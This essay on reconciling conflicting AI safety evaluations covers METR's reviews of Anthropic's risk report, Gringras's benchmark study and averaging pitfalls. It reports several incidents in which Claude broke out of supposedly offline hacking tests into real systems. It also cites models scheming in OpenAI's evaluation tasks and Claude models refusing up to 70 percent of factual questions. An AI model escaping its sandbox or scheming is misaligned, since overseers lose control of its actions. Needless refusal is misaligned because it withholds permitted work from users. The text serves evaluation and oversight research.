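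METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI might automate research and development, are more consistent than they look. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. That judgment was about the evidence, and the risk may well have been very low anyway. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

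### When a wider search overturns a count

Sometimes a later search does refute an earlier verdict. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have been online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

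The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts. That count could still be correct for those transcripts, but it was not the total, because a fourth incident occurred outside them. Reading the same transcripts more carefully would not have found it, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

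The four known incidents serve as a small positive control. Finding all four puts the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the detection rate at only 47 percent, even if the incidents were independent. They were not, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. An incident of a different kind might be harder to detect.

### Rankings that differ between benchmarks

The post about the three government institutes also describes a large study of safety benchmarks, and says that models' safety rankings "reverse completely" depending on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a revised version of the study, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. The four benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

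One model can be less biased than another and more sycophantic, so most reversals between such benchmarks are not contradictions. The rankings conflict only if someone treats each as a measure of "safety" in general. Gringras tested whether the four scores support a single overall measure, using a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. The post had put the coefficient at zero, but the revised estimate is 0.251, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so an overall score might be useless or quite good. This uncertainty is a sound reason not to base a release decision on an overall score, but it doesn't show that the rankings reverse completely.

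The data also changed between the two versions. All the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras removed them. Those answers had produced the lowest sycophancy score in the post.

A reversal on a single benchmark would be more troubling, and Gringras reports one. On the same sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best when the models chose from a list of answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best when they answered in their own words. But this experiment averaged only 44 questions per model, benchmark and condition, so chance could have changed which model led. In the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice questions on sycophancy, the post reports that Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49 to 43 percent. So the format may not have caused the reversal. The scoring also differed between formats, since a program extracted the chosen option and a language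 model rated the free answers.

Another result from Gringras, based on more data, comes from running the models inside software that splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. On the sycophancy questions, Opus fell from 49 to 32 percent and Llama 4 rose from 11 to 30 percent, which cut Opus's lead from 38 points to 2. The software usually dropped the list of possible answers before passing on the parts, so the test was not quite the same. A company that plans to use a model inside such software should test it there.

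Another reason for caution is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Automated scoring and a plan registered in advance reduce the risk of bias, but Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model.

### Why averaging is usually wrong

Averaging is a poor way to reconcile conflicting verdicts. In the example with models A and B, the quick laboratory measured 0.1 percent for B and the patient one measured 63 percent. The average is about 32 percent, which is the correct rate for an attacker who makes 381 attempts per request, but probably no one, including the two laboratories, had such an attacker in mind.

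The average also depends on which laboratories ran a test. With one laboratory of each kind, B averages 32 percent and looks worse than A. With 12 quick laboratories and one patient one, B averages just under 5 percent and looks slightly better, although neither model has changed. A majority vote has the same defect. If nine short searches find nothing and one long search finds a failure that others can reproduce, the model has that failure even though the vote is nine to one against it.

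Averaging over different scenarios loses information too. OpenAI ran each of 13 scheming tasks 100 times during the exchange with Anthropic. A model that schemes in 65 percent of runs on one task and never on the other 12 averages 5 percent, the same as a model that schemes in 5 percent of runs on every task. The first model's developer should start with that one task, but can't tell this from the average. OpenAI acknowledges that outliers can dominate its average, so it also counted the tasks on which each model's rate was zero, below 5 percent and below 50 percent.

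Evaluators should combine their results by adding up the counts when they have run the same search on the same model with equally good judges. If one team found 3 failures in 1,000 attempts and another found 9 in 2,000, the best estimate of the failure rate is 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 percent.

### Conflicts about values

One objection to the whole procedure is that some conflicts are about how much harm is acceptable, not about measurement. Two regulators may accept every figure for model B, agree that 1,000 people will each ask it once for something dangerous, and therefore expect one harmful reply. If one regulator thinks the model's benefits justify that reply and the other doesn't, further testing won't resolve their disagreement.

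The objection is correct, and it applies even before the final decision, because a judge needs a standard of harm and people disagree about what that standard should be. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a question about which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past. They described discriminatory laws and propaganda, and added that understanding this history helps people counter it. OpenAI lists this among the failures, though a history teacher might well call it a good answer.

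Sometimes verdicts conflict because the standard itself is unclear. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows program and their collaborators generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and the scenarios also exposed contradictions in the written specification the researchers examined. If a specification requires two incompatible things, two judges can apply it carefully and reach opposite verdicts. Its writers then have to decide which principle takes priority.

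Even where measurement can't settle a conflict, it can show how much depends on the values. On OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and a bold model answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points:

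cautious model = 15 − 15c

bold model = 50 − 50c

The bold model scores higher if c is below 1, and the cautious one if c is above 1. A quiz player might set c at 0.2 and a doctor at 20, and each can choose a model without agreeing on c. Its exact value matters only to people who put it close to 1.

Evaluators should still try the other steps before they attribute a conflict to values. The regulator who rejects model B may expect each person to try 1,000 times instead of once. That would be a factual disagreement about attackers, and evidence could change either regulator's mind.
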